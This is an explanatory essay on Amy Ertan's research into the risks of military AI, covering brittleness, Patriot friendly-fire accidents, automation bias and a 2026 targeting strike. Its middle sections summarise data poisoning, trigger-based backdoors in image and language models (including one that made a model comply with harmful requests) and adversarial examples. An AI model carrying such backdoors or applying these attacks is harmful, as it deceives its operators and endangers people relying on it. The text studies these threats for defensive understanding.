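# Amy Ertan on the risks of adopting AI in defence organisations

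## Who Amy Ertan is and what she studied

Amy Ertan is a cyber security researcher who has written about what can go wrong when armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). She took her doctorate in information security at Royal Holloway, University of London, and then became a cyber and hybrid policy officer at NATO Headquarters in Brussels. ("Hybrid" is NATO's term for hostile activity that mixes military and non-military means, such as sabotage and disinformation.) Her main work on military AI appeared in 2021 and 2022. In most of it she examines institutions as much as machines, asking what a defence ministry buys, whether its people understand what it has bought, and what happens when they trust it too much.

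Ertan's doctoral thesis was *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts* (2022). She wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military* (2021) with Maggie Gray, then a Stanford University student and research intern, for the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn that is outside NATO's command structure. She also wrote a chapter with Edward Hunter Christie, *NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on the alliance's policies on adopting AI and using it responsibly. The arguments in the report and the chapter are therefore as much her co-authors' as hers.

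### Career

Ertan graduated from Oxford in philosophy, politics and economics in 2014. Her early jobs were in the private sector, and the Belfer Center's *Amy Ertan* lists one as strategic cyber intelligence analyst. In 2017 she joined Royal Holloway's doctoral training centre for cyber security. She recalls in *Post-PhD thoughts on the Cyber Security field* (2023) that she arrived as a "disillusioned city worker" who hoped to become a technical wizard. She studied alongside mathematicians, geographers, psychologists and people with military backgrounds, and her thesis draws more on war studies and security governance than on computer science.

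Royal Holloway lists three fellowships that overlapped with her doctorate. She was a data protection fellow at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro from July 2019 to July 2020. From July 2020 to July 2022 she held a predoctoral cybersecurity fellowship at the Belfer Center, Harvard's research centre for science and international affairs. She was also a visiting scholar at the CCDCOE from August 2020 to July 2021. During that time she and Gray did their survey, and she co-edited the essay collection *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (2020).

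Ertan passed her viva, the oral examination for a British doctorate, around the middle of 2022, and the university awarded the degree that October. She helped develop cyber policy across the alliance at NATO Headquarters, according to *Amy Ertan*, a biography from William & Mary, an American university. She still held that job in July 2023, when she published her recollections of the doctorate. That is the last dated confirmation, and it is more than three years old, so she may no longer work there. In any case, the 2021 report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the policy of the CCDCOE or NATO.

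### The evidence and its limits

For her thesis, Ertan studied British, American and NATO approaches to military AI. She read unclassified literature and policy papers, observed people who work on the subject, and interviewed experts. The observation was a form of ethnography, in which a researcher spends time in a community and records how its members think and act. The Belfer Center's seminar notice, *Approaching Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, describes her interviewees as current and former military, technical and policy specialists. She asked them about technical security, hype, the role of private companies in military AI, and how states perceive an AI arms race.

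Neither that notice nor the thesis abstract gives the number of interviewees, which makes the findings harder to weigh. For example, the abstract reports that defence practitioners increasingly think states must adopt AI, but without a count, a reader cannot tell a broad consensus from a dozen similar opinions. People who agree to an interview about military AI also probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. Interviews of this kind are good at bringing out worries that official papers omit, but they cannot establish how often the things people worry about happen.

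Ertan's report with Gray surveys published sources on every NATO member as of January 2021. For each country, they looked for a national AI strategy, noted how it dealt with security, and listed the systems that the armed forces had or planned to have. They sorted these systems into four groups: vehicles; missiles, aircraft, and air and missile defence; data analysis; and logistics and personnel. Most earlier research on military AI in practice had looked at the United States, China and Russia, so the coverage of smaller allies was new. Royal Holloway dates the report's publication to December 2021, and by then they had added a passage on the AI strategy that NATO adopted that October.

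Secrecy badly limits this survey, as Gray and Ertan acknowledge, because many states will be hiding the exact nature of their investments. A country may have a classified programme that the survey doesn't list, or may look further ahead than it is because it likes to advertise its technology. One of the report's main findings is a significant capability gap between the members who invest heavily in AI and those who do not. Such a gap is very plausible, but some of the difference seen in open sources must come from how much each country publicises its work.

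Gray and Ertan relied on descriptions by manufacturers, governments, armed forces and academics to decide whether a system counted as autonomous or AI-enabled, and did not examine the technology themselves. For example, they call the MAST-9, an uncrewed vessel, autonomous because its maker, L3Harris, does, though manufacturers have an obvious incentive to use the word. The survey therefore records what people publicly claimed about these systems at the start of 2021, almost six years ago. It cannot show how well the systems worked or what accidents remain classified.

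### What counts as AI, and what counts as autonomous

The labels are imprecise partly because people in defence use "AI" for very different machines. Gray and Ertan start with the broad definition from NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, which describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that typically require human intelligence. They then adopt a division of AI into waves, which the organisation shares with the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

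First-wave AI follows rules written by human experts, mostly in the form "if this happens, do that". It does not learn from data and cannot handle situations the rules don't cover. This makes it brittle, meaning it tends to fail when conditions differ slightly from those its designers expected. The American Patriot air defence system is an example. In its fully autonomous mode, Patriot's computers can identify, target and attack an incoming threat without a person's approval.

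Second-wave AI uses machine learning, in which developers train statistical models on data. Developers don't have to write down what a missile launcher looks like, because a model given many images, often labelled, picks up patterns that let it recognise a launcher in a new photograph. The report's military example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to analyse drone footage in the fight against Islamic State. Because such a model depends entirely on its training data, an enemy who can corrupt the data can teach it something false. This attack is called data poisoning.

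Gray and Ertan quote a separate distinction, between automated and autonomous functions, from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for the alliance's future development. Both kinds of function complete their tasks without human intervention. An automated function works through a fixed set of inputs, rules and outputs, and its behaviour is largely predictable. An autonomous function's behaviour arises from the interaction between its programming and its surroundings, and it may adapt to unexpected situations or learn. A small reconnaissance drone such as the American RQ-11 Raven is close to the automated end when it flies a preprogrammed route. The Turkish drones that use machine learning to navigate and identify targets are better candidates for autonomy in this sense.

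The report does not keep to that distinction. Gray and Ertan list the Raven among autonomous systems because manufacturers and governments do. They generally use "autonomous" for machines, mostly first-wave ones, that physically operate on their own and respond to their environment, and "AI" for second-wave software that analyses data, controls equipment or supports decisions. In a footnote they concede that many so-called autonomous systems would be more accurately described as automated. So when they write that armed forces have used autonomous systems for decades, they mainly mean rule-based equipment like Patriot. Such equipment made up most of the systems NATO militaries had in 2021.

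How a machine was built and how much it may do alone are largely independent. Patriot, which does not learn, can fire without approval, while Project Maven used deep learning to analyse video. Anyone who assumes the risk begins with machine learning will overlook older systems, which have had authority over weapons for much longer.

### Why armed forces want it

Ertan does not oppose military AI. The report with Gray argues that NATO members "must continue to develop" machine learning and gives several reasons why armed forces find the technology attractive.

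One is performance. AI had already outperformed people at some demanding tasks, and Gray and Ertan hope for more precise weapons, more accurate analysis and earlier warning of attacks. Their opening example is a simulated dogfight in August 2020 in which, they write, an AI-controlled F-16 designed by Google's DeepMind beat a human pilot 5 to 0. But DARPA, which ran the contest, identified the winner in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) as Heron Systems, a small firm in Maryland. DeepMind was not among the eight teams that took part.

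The score is correct, but it supports less than the report concludes from it. Heron's program defeated the seven other teams' programs and then won five straight fights against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot, who flew in a virtual reality simulator. The fights were all close-range combat in what the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called a "limited environment", and DARPA had yet to move on to real aircraft. The other successes that Gray and Ertan cite are civilian ones in chess, Go, protein folding and the diagnosis of cancer. Their argument from performance therefore relied on a single military example, which was a simulation, though they acknowledge that the capabilities were still relatively untested.

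The argument from speed is easier to accept. Computers process information much faster than people, and officials facing a possible nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide on a response. Some systems also move too quickly for anyone to control by hand. A missile defence that waits for a person to work through the data may respond too late to stop the missile.

Robots can also do the work that soldiers call dull, dirty and dangerous. They can clear mines or scout a hostile area without risking a soldier's life, and they can patrol for long periods without food or sleep, which frees people for other tasks. This seems to be the least contentious reason for adopting AI, since much of the benefit comes from first-wave machines and does not depend on software making better decisions than people.

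The last reason is competition with rivals. Ertan's thesis reports a growing view among defence practitioners and policy experts that states must adopt AI to gain or keep an advantage over their adversaries. Her abstract speaks of "perceived" advantages and puts "AI arms race" in quotation marks, which suggests she doesn't fully endorse the idea. Her caution is justified, because the experts' belief is evidence of pressure on governments but doesn't show that the advantage exists. Whether or not it does, a government that thinks its rivals are racing has a reason to buy sooner and test less, and its purchases then give the rivals the same reason. The 2021 report adds to this pressure by warning that allies who fall behind may be less able to respond in a faster conflict.

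### Three groups of problems

The thesis sorts the problems of military AI into technical, organisational and strategic ones. The technical problems include cyber security and data protection, which concern whether an enemy can break into, mislead or steal from a system, and whether its owners can keep its data safe. The organisational problems are barriers to procurement, the culture of military innovation, and how much people across a force know about AI. The two strategic worries are that war may speed up until people have no time to understand or interrupt what the machines are doing, and that arms-race behaviour may widen the differences in capability between states.

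Speed is both a reason to adopt AI and one of its dangers, because an automatic defence responds faster by removing the pause in which an operator could have checked it. Better engineering can make the unchecked decisions more reliable, but it will not remove this conflict. The groups also overlap. A force that does not understand machine learning is unlikely to ask a supplier the right questions about data poisoning, so an organisational weakness at the time of purchase becomes a technical one in the field.

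Ertan's research focuses on harm that nobody planned. In March 2021 she discussed it with Ed Stacey of Strife, a blog based at King's College London, in an interview about AI and offensive cyber operations. Royal Holloway's *Strife Blog Offensive Cyber Series* (2021) summarises her doctoral subject as the "unforeseen and unintended security consequences" of developing and implementing military AI. Her concern differs from the fear that a government will build a weapon to do something terrible, because the people in her account mostly have good reasons for what they do. For example, a navy that buys a faster defence system wants to protect its crews, but it may discover only in an emergency that nobody on board can tell a correct alarm from a false one in time.

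## How military AI fails and how it can be attacked

A military AI system can fail by accident or because somebody attacks it. Gray and Ertan cover both in a short chapter of their 2021 report, starting with accidents, then attacks on a model during training, then attacks on a trained model in use. Other researchers ran the attack experiments they cite, all on civilian text or pictures.

Accidents and attacks require different tests. If a force tries a system in a thousand typical situations, it learns roughly how often the system will fail by accident in similar situations. It learns much less about how the system will withstand an attacker, who will search for an input that nobody tested.

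### Brittleness and scarce data

Gray and Ertan call AI brittle, writing that it "only works in very specific situations" and can "fail spectacularly" outside them. They apply the word to both rule-based systems and the machine learning of 2021. Their example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with no attacker involved. Machine learning systems fail when their inputs stop resembling their training data. For example, Hinton's *Adversarial AI* (2023) reports that some image recognition models failed on images of deserts.

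"Very specific situations" fairly described most systems in 2021, but it is too strong for the general-purpose models of 2026. The narrower point that performance drops when conditions shift has held up better. DARPA's research programme description, *SABER: Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), attributes the problem to the statistical nature of machine learning and notes that researchers have put significant work into it.

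More training data would help, but armed forces often can't get it. Gray and Ertan write that real military data tends to be highly classified, and that there may be too little of it to train a model adequately. A company can collect millions of labelled photographs of cats, but nobody has that many of a rival's newest missile launcher. Gray and Ertan therefore expect developers to train many military models on simulated data, which may not represent the real world accurately.

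They cite no experiment for this step, but the reasoning is sound. Whoever builds the simulation decides how mud, shadows and camouflage nets look, and the model learns from those decisions. If real launchers look different, the model may miss them. Testing it in the same simulator won't reveal the problem, because the test images contain the same mistakes as the training images. Ertan had raised the general worry on her own a little earlier, in a presentation called *The Security Implications of AI-Enabled Technology in the Military* (2020), where she contrasted talk of an "AI arms race" with research on the risks of using the technology without sufficient validation and oversight.

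### Attacks during training

An adversary may corrupt even good data. Gray and Ertan cite four routes to data poisoning identified by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An insider can replace data, a hacker can break in and switch it, somebody can plant false samples in openly available data, or an adversary can deliberately behave in a way that sets a false precedent.

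Staged behaviour is the most distinctively military of these, and it requires no access to the victim's computers. A navy that knows a rival records its movements could make the same conspicuous preparations before every harmless exercise for years, until the rival's model predicts that no attack will follow them. A search for tampering would find nothing, because every record in the rival's dataset would be true.

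Insiders and hackers are more familiar problems, and both fall under the cyber security and data protection challenges in Ertan's thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*. A force can vet its staff, restrict access to training data and log every change. These measures do not protect against staged behaviour, and they protect public data only after the force has collected it. Guarding the finished model does not make up for bad data either. Hinton notes that an encrypted cloud does not help if the model was already poisoned in development.

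Gray and Ertan cite a study in which 3% poisoned training data raised an algorithm's error rate from 12% to 23%, but they don't name the task. The study, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), reports that result for a simple model that sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative.

In one respect this result is worse than it sounds. The model had a defence that discarded suspicious training examples, and the researchers assumed the defender knew exactly what a typical positive or negative review looked like, which no real defender would. But they also favoured the attacker by assuming he or she knew the learning method and all of the clean training data.

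The same defence worked well on two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish. With poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data, the error rate stayed at or below 4%. But when the defender had to estimate what was typical from data that included the poison, the same amount pushed the error rate on the digits to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that vulnerability depends heavily on the dataset, a qualification the 2021 report omits. A military force therefore cannot infer from results on film reviews how vulnerable its own radar or drone data is.

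Their attack also made the model worse in general, which its owners might notice. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In Hinton's example, an attacker adds a small red square to harmful images and labels them as harmless. The model learns that a red square means "safe" and later lets through any harmful image that has one.

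### Poisoning large language models

The most important recent evidence on backdoors comes from research by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, in which Ertan was not involved. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. That would make large models safer, because a fixed percentage of an enormous dataset is too much text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

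The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. The researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

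This makes tainted public data a more serious route of attack than it looked in 2021, at least for armed forces that use language models built on web text. A larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant documents without raising the number needed. But it is simple to teach a model to produce gibberish, and a backdoor that subtly altered an intelligence summary might take many more examples. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

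### Attacks on a trained model

A model trained only on clean data can still misread an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool it. Gray and Ertan describe a study in which "some noise" made an image recognition model classify a panda as a gibbon with over 99% certainty. The altered photograph looked the same as the original to a person.

This is the best-known image from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers used GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period, and changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would push the model towards error, then changed all the pixels at once, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for what they added.

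The simplest kind of model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this works. If there are *n* pixels with weights of average size *m*, and the attacker moves every pixel by a small amount *ε* in the most damaging direction, the total shifts by *ε* × *m* × *n*. With *ε* at 0.01 and *m* at 0.5, the shift is 5 for a picture of 1,000 pixels and 500 for one of 100,000, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, so most of it cancels out. A dusty lens is therefore very unlikely to cause this mistake by chance, though it may cause others.

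Gray and Ertan argue that because the panda model learned from the largest public set of images, models trained on less data will "certainly" have the same weakness. That claim is too strong, because a large dataset does not make a model robust to attack and the experiment did not compare datasets of different sizes. Their conclusion is still likely to be right for models of that era, because Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled several other kinds of model, including very simple ones that recognised handwritten digits.

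In the remaining experiment, according to Gray and Ertan, researchers tricked an image classifier into identifying a machine gun as a helicopter "by modifying just a few pixels". The source is *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), who attacked Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. They limited how far each pixel could change, to a tenth of its full range, but not how many pixels could change. They aimed to remove every gun-related label from a picture of guns. Morris (2017), who covered the work for *Fortune*, reported that the service labelled the picture "helicopter" instead.

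How the attackers found the right changes matters more than the number of pixels. They could not look inside Google's system, so they sent it altered pictures and used its answers to guide the next alteration. In a separate test on 1,000 images, where the classifier returned only its ten most likely labels, an attack took about 104,000 queries on average. Making pictures that still fooled a classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees took an average of 3.78 million queries, even when the attacker could see the score for every label. An enemy can repeatedly query a public website but can hardly do the same to software inside an air defence battery.

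### Third-party datasets

An enemy can avoid querying a system by attacking a copy of it, which is one reason the source of a model's data matters. Gray and Ertan argue that the shortage of military data leads developers to use third-party datasets, which adversaries may also be able to reach. An adversary could use them to replicate a system and then look for ways to neutralise it. Secrecy therefore protects a force's own data, but it also leaves developers with too little to work with, so they turn to sources that the enemy may be able to read or poison.

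Researchers disagree about how well an attack developed on a copy of a model works on the original. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory about warfare systems, states that attacks often work across models trained for the same task, even when their design and training data differ. Ilyas and colleagues, however, wrote that such attacks are less effective at best and sometimes fail entirely. That may not matter to an attacker who can try many times, but it would matter to someone hiding aircraft from a single reconnaissance flight.

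Hinton explains that an attacker may also reconstruct a model, or extract sensitive information about its training data, by sending the model many inputs and recording the outputs. For a military model, that information may be classified, so the theft can be serious in itself, and it can also help the attacker deceive the system later.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Gray and Ertan conclude from the image experiments that an adversary could hide its equipment from an AI system by making "small physical tweaks" to it, but the experiments don't establish that. The researchers controlled every pixel in the digital images of the panda and the guns, whereas a tank crew controls only the surface of its tank, not the enemy's camera, the camera's distance from the tank or the light.

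Patrick Hinton, a British Army officer, makes this objection in detail in an article the Alan Turing Institute published just after he finished a fellowship at RUSI, a London defence think tank. He writes that most research on adversarial camouflage used still images with coloured patches pasted onto them. A real patch must keep working as a drone flies over and views it from many angles. In one experiment with patches woven into camouflage paint, models still identified a moving vehicle correctly every 3.3 seconds of video, which was enough to track it. The researchers also concluded that a truly deceptive patch would have to be the size of a football field.

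This is good evidence that a moving vehicle is hard to hide from continuous video. It is weaker for fixed targets, as Hinton acknowledges, and an army has many of those, such as ammunition dumps and parked aircraft. He also mentions an experiment in which a small sticker on a 35 mph sign led a Tesla to read it as 85 mph, so physical attacks sometimes work. His objections about angles and distance barely apply to data poisoning, which he considers a significant threat.

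Others thought the problem was neglected rather than overhyped. Two months after Hinton's article, a commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that policymakers should pay more attention to adversarial attacks and the "vast gulf" in measures against them. The American laboratory's paper went further, saying that special camouflage can "trivially" deceive machine vision. That is hard to reconcile with the football field. Hinton's evidence is more persuasive for moving vehicles, because it comes from the kind of video a drone would record.

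Neither side has much evidence from realistic conditions, so confident claims in either direction are premature. A review for the British government, Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, found that academics usually test their work in laboratories and with "unrealistic threat models", meaning unrealistic assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. DARPA, the agency responsible for much of America's military research, made a similar point in 2025 when it described SABER. It said researchers had confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoning, deceptive patches and model theft, but had typically worked with "relatively pristine control".

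### Defences

The oldest defence against adversarial examples is to train a model on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits and cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the improved model was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so an operator could not have relied on low confidence as a warning. The method mainly prepares a model for attacks its developers have thought of, and the American laboratory found that many defences against specific attacks fail against others.

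Filtering the training data has a similar weakness. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes three attacks designed to get past a broad range of filters, and all three significantly raised error rates on emails and film reviews. A filter that catches known attacks may therefore give its owner false confidence. The authors recommended testing defences against attackers who know about them and try to evade them.

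A July 2026 memorandum on data poisoning from INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, groups defences by whether developers apply them to the data before training, to the learning process during it, or to the finished model. It compares them with a view to combining them in layers. Layering seems sensible, since Hinton reports that a specialised attack can overcome any known defence. He adds that careful preparation of inputs and good model design can weaken most attacks, and that a force can make attacks harder by keeping the details of its systems secret.

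A poisoned model is harder to repair than ordinary software, which a supplier can patch while customers keep using it. The model's owner may have to retrain it from an earlier, untainted version, which Hinton warns can be very costly. To do that, a force must have kept such a version and be able to tell when the bad data got in.

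## Trust, speed and human oversight

No technical defence stops every failure, so armed forces also rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. This human oversight works only if somebody can understand what the system is doing, is willing to doubt it, and can stop it in time. Two of Ertan's texts, read together, support an argument that these conditions may not hold:

1. Operators cannot see how a machine-learning system reaches its output (Gray and Ertan, 2021).
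2. People trust computers too much, even when they know the computers are flawed (Gray and Ertan again).
3. AI speeds up warfare until people may have no time to understand or intervene (Ertan's thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*).
4. Therefore, a human in the process does not by itself make it safe.

Each premise supports the conclusion independently. Operators may approve whatever is on the screen even when they have an hour to decide, and they may be too late to stop a system even if they understand it perfectly. This makes the argument hard to refute and the problem hard to fix. For example, software that explains its output is little help when the operator has only seconds to decide, because the explanation takes time to read.

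### Opacity, overtrust and lack of time

The "black box" problem is worst in deep neural networks, which can have billions of nodes, simple units that pass numbers to one another. An operator can see, for example, the photograph that goes in and the label that comes out, but the calculation between them is too complicated for a person to follow. Gray and Ertan think this is partly why nobody has found a reliable protection against adversarial examples. They also warn that an unexpected and unexplained decision by a military system could cause a catastrophe.

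The premise that AI is opaque is true of deep learning, but opacity matters less than it appears. Soldiers safely use a lot of equipment whose workings they couldn't explain, because they know roughly how often it fails and in what conditions. An operator can also reject a result without following the calculation, for example when a flight plan shows a friendly aircraft where the system has reported a hostile one. Opacity does more harm in unfamiliar situations, when past reliability is a poor guide and the operator has nothing else to check the result against.

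Gray and Ertan illustrate overtrust, or automation bias, with a flight simulation in which pilots had a good but imperfect autopilot. These pilots tended to make more mistakes and were more likely to miss problems the computer didn't point out. They even made decisions that contradicted their training if the computer prompted them to.

Gray and Ertan cite this study second-hand, from a 2019 paper on nuclear stability by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green. They don't say how many pilots took part or how many more mistakes the pilots made. The size of the effect matters, because an autopilot that causes a few mistakes while preventing many others would still be worth having.

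The premise about speed is more cautious, since Ertan writes only that people "may not have time", which is surely true of some systems. In missile defence, the time available depends on the incoming missile, and people cannot direct each step of an interception, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In a planned bombing campaign, the attacker largely sets the pace, so if there is too little time for review, that is partly the commanders' choice.

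### The Patriot shootdowns

Gray and Ertan's main case is Patriot's destruction of two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's review of the accidents. He isn't a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the system's automatic mode in 1992 and says the warning had no effect. But his account is much more detailed than the 2021 report's.

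In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a very high tolerance of risk made sense. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

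In the first accident, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Gray and Ertan, one cause was that the jet's friend-or-foe signal was not on. They write that the operators authorised the shot, but also that the system was in automatic mode, in which it needs no authorisation. Hawley does not settle whether the crew authorised the shot, but he says the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. In either case, people could have prevented the shot.

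Commanders then decided they wanted a second look before any launch. Crews put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". A few days later, electromagnetic interference made a radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead.

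The second accident is better evidence for Ertan's conclusion than the first. Commanders had added a human check to prevent a repeat, and it failed within days. The tactical director either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Overtrust may have made him less suspicious of the false missile, but it does not explain why he misunderstood the controls.

Gray and Ertan, citing Scharre's *Army of None*, report that an Army investigation found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. Hawley confirms the substance of this but holds the Army responsible. He writes that unquestioning trust was the Army's stance before the war and that both crews did what they had been trained to do. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had used less experienced crews and trained them less. Its board of inquiry later criticised the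 training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted.

The Army had taught its crews to trust the machine, and soldiers with different training might have hesitated. The case is therefore weaker evidence for automation bias as a general human tendency than Gray and Ertan imply. It fits better with Ertan's wider interest in institutions.

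Training also has limits. Operators of an automatic system spend most of their time watching it work correctly, and a long run of success makes them less careful. When something odd happens, they are slow to notice and take back control. The general who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise reliably under these conditions. He adds that officials confidently said Patriot was under "positive human control" even when this meant little more than a "warm body" at the console.

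### Does Patriot tell us about machine learning?

Gray and Ertan write that the accidents clearly showed the "inherent brittleness and vulnerabilities of AI". But Patriot is a first-wave system, complicated but not a black box in the way a deep neural network is. The shootdowns therefore cannot support the first premise. They also don't show how often a modern image classifier would mistake a jet for a missile, and a learned system might well do better than Patriot did.

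Overtrust does not seem to depend on the kind of software. An operator sees a symbol on a screen and has a short time to accept or reject it, whether the symbol came from a rule or a statistical model. Nothing about machine learning would make a tired or hurried operator more vigilant.

Hawley argues that operators need deep knowledge of how a system's algorithms work to intervene well, but machine learning may also remove this remedy. A crew can in principle learn Patriot's rules, but it cannot learn a deep neural network in the same way. It would have to rely on experience of when the model fails, and that experience may go out of date whenever the supplier retrains it.

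Kunertova (2026) makes a similar argument in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation. She considers people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because they fall for phishing, have cognitive biases and may lose skills as they hand tasks to machines. Her evidence comes from expert interviews, a closed workshop and imagined scenarios, so it reflects informed opinion rather than measurements of how operators behave.

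AI may also change the human's job. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on the literature and interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The researchers expect AI to reshape command posts, operating concepts and even military identity, and list legal accountability among the difficulties. If they are right, a rule that a commander must approve each decision may mean less than it did when staff officers gathered and weighed the evidence themselves.

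### Maven and the Minab school strike

US forces have since used AI in targeting on a very large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that they used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The US-Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, according to O'Connor's *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

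A thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. That isn't the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some targets beforehand. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor writes that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

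Others reject the emphasis on AI. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people for the strike. Military Times summarised their complaint as being that stale data, curated by humans, went into Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

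These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If some people left an old record in a database and others accepted the resulting target without checking it, then people caused the mistake, partly by trusting the software too much. But the public does not know what the reviewers saw, how long they had or whether they raised doubts. The claim of over-reliance depends on officials describing an unpublished inquiry, so it is only plausible support for the overtrust premise. The black-box problem seems to have mattered little, because the known error was a wrong label that an analyst could have read and corrected.

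The premise about speed has somewhat better support. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an analysis on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, notes that reports attributed the lack of re-verification to the fast-moving opening of the campaign. But an official said in a CNN report, carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures also went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Either more time on the day or an accurate database might have saved the school.

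Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. That suggests a kind of oversight that Ertan's argument does not rule out, since people who cannot review a strike in seconds can still study its effects later and correct the system before it repeats the mistake.

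### Too little trust

Gray and Ertan's chapter on vulnerabilities deals only with trusting a system too much. Hawley also describes the danger of trusting it too little. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on supervising every interception may be overwhelmed and let through missiles that the system could have stopped.

Something similar happened after the F-18 was lost. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation first, so the order effectively took Patriot out of use. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the units, which Hawley attributes to luck.

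Minab may show both dangers, because the military may have trusted its target list too much and used too little software to check it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to review. The check need not have been sophisticated, since Semafor notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

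People under pressure also make deadly mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. To show that AI makes such accidents more likely, one would need to compare it with what hurried people do without it.

Hawley advises building trust gradually, so that crews learn from experience when to rely on a system and when to look more closely. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had not made the training substantially longer, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

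## Whether defence organisations are ready: the UK and NATO

A ministry decides which system an army's crews get and who tests it first, while the army decides how long they train. Ertan's thesis, *Exploring the Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Contexts*, describes organisational problems with procurement, innovation culture and knowledge, any of which can let an unsafe system into service.

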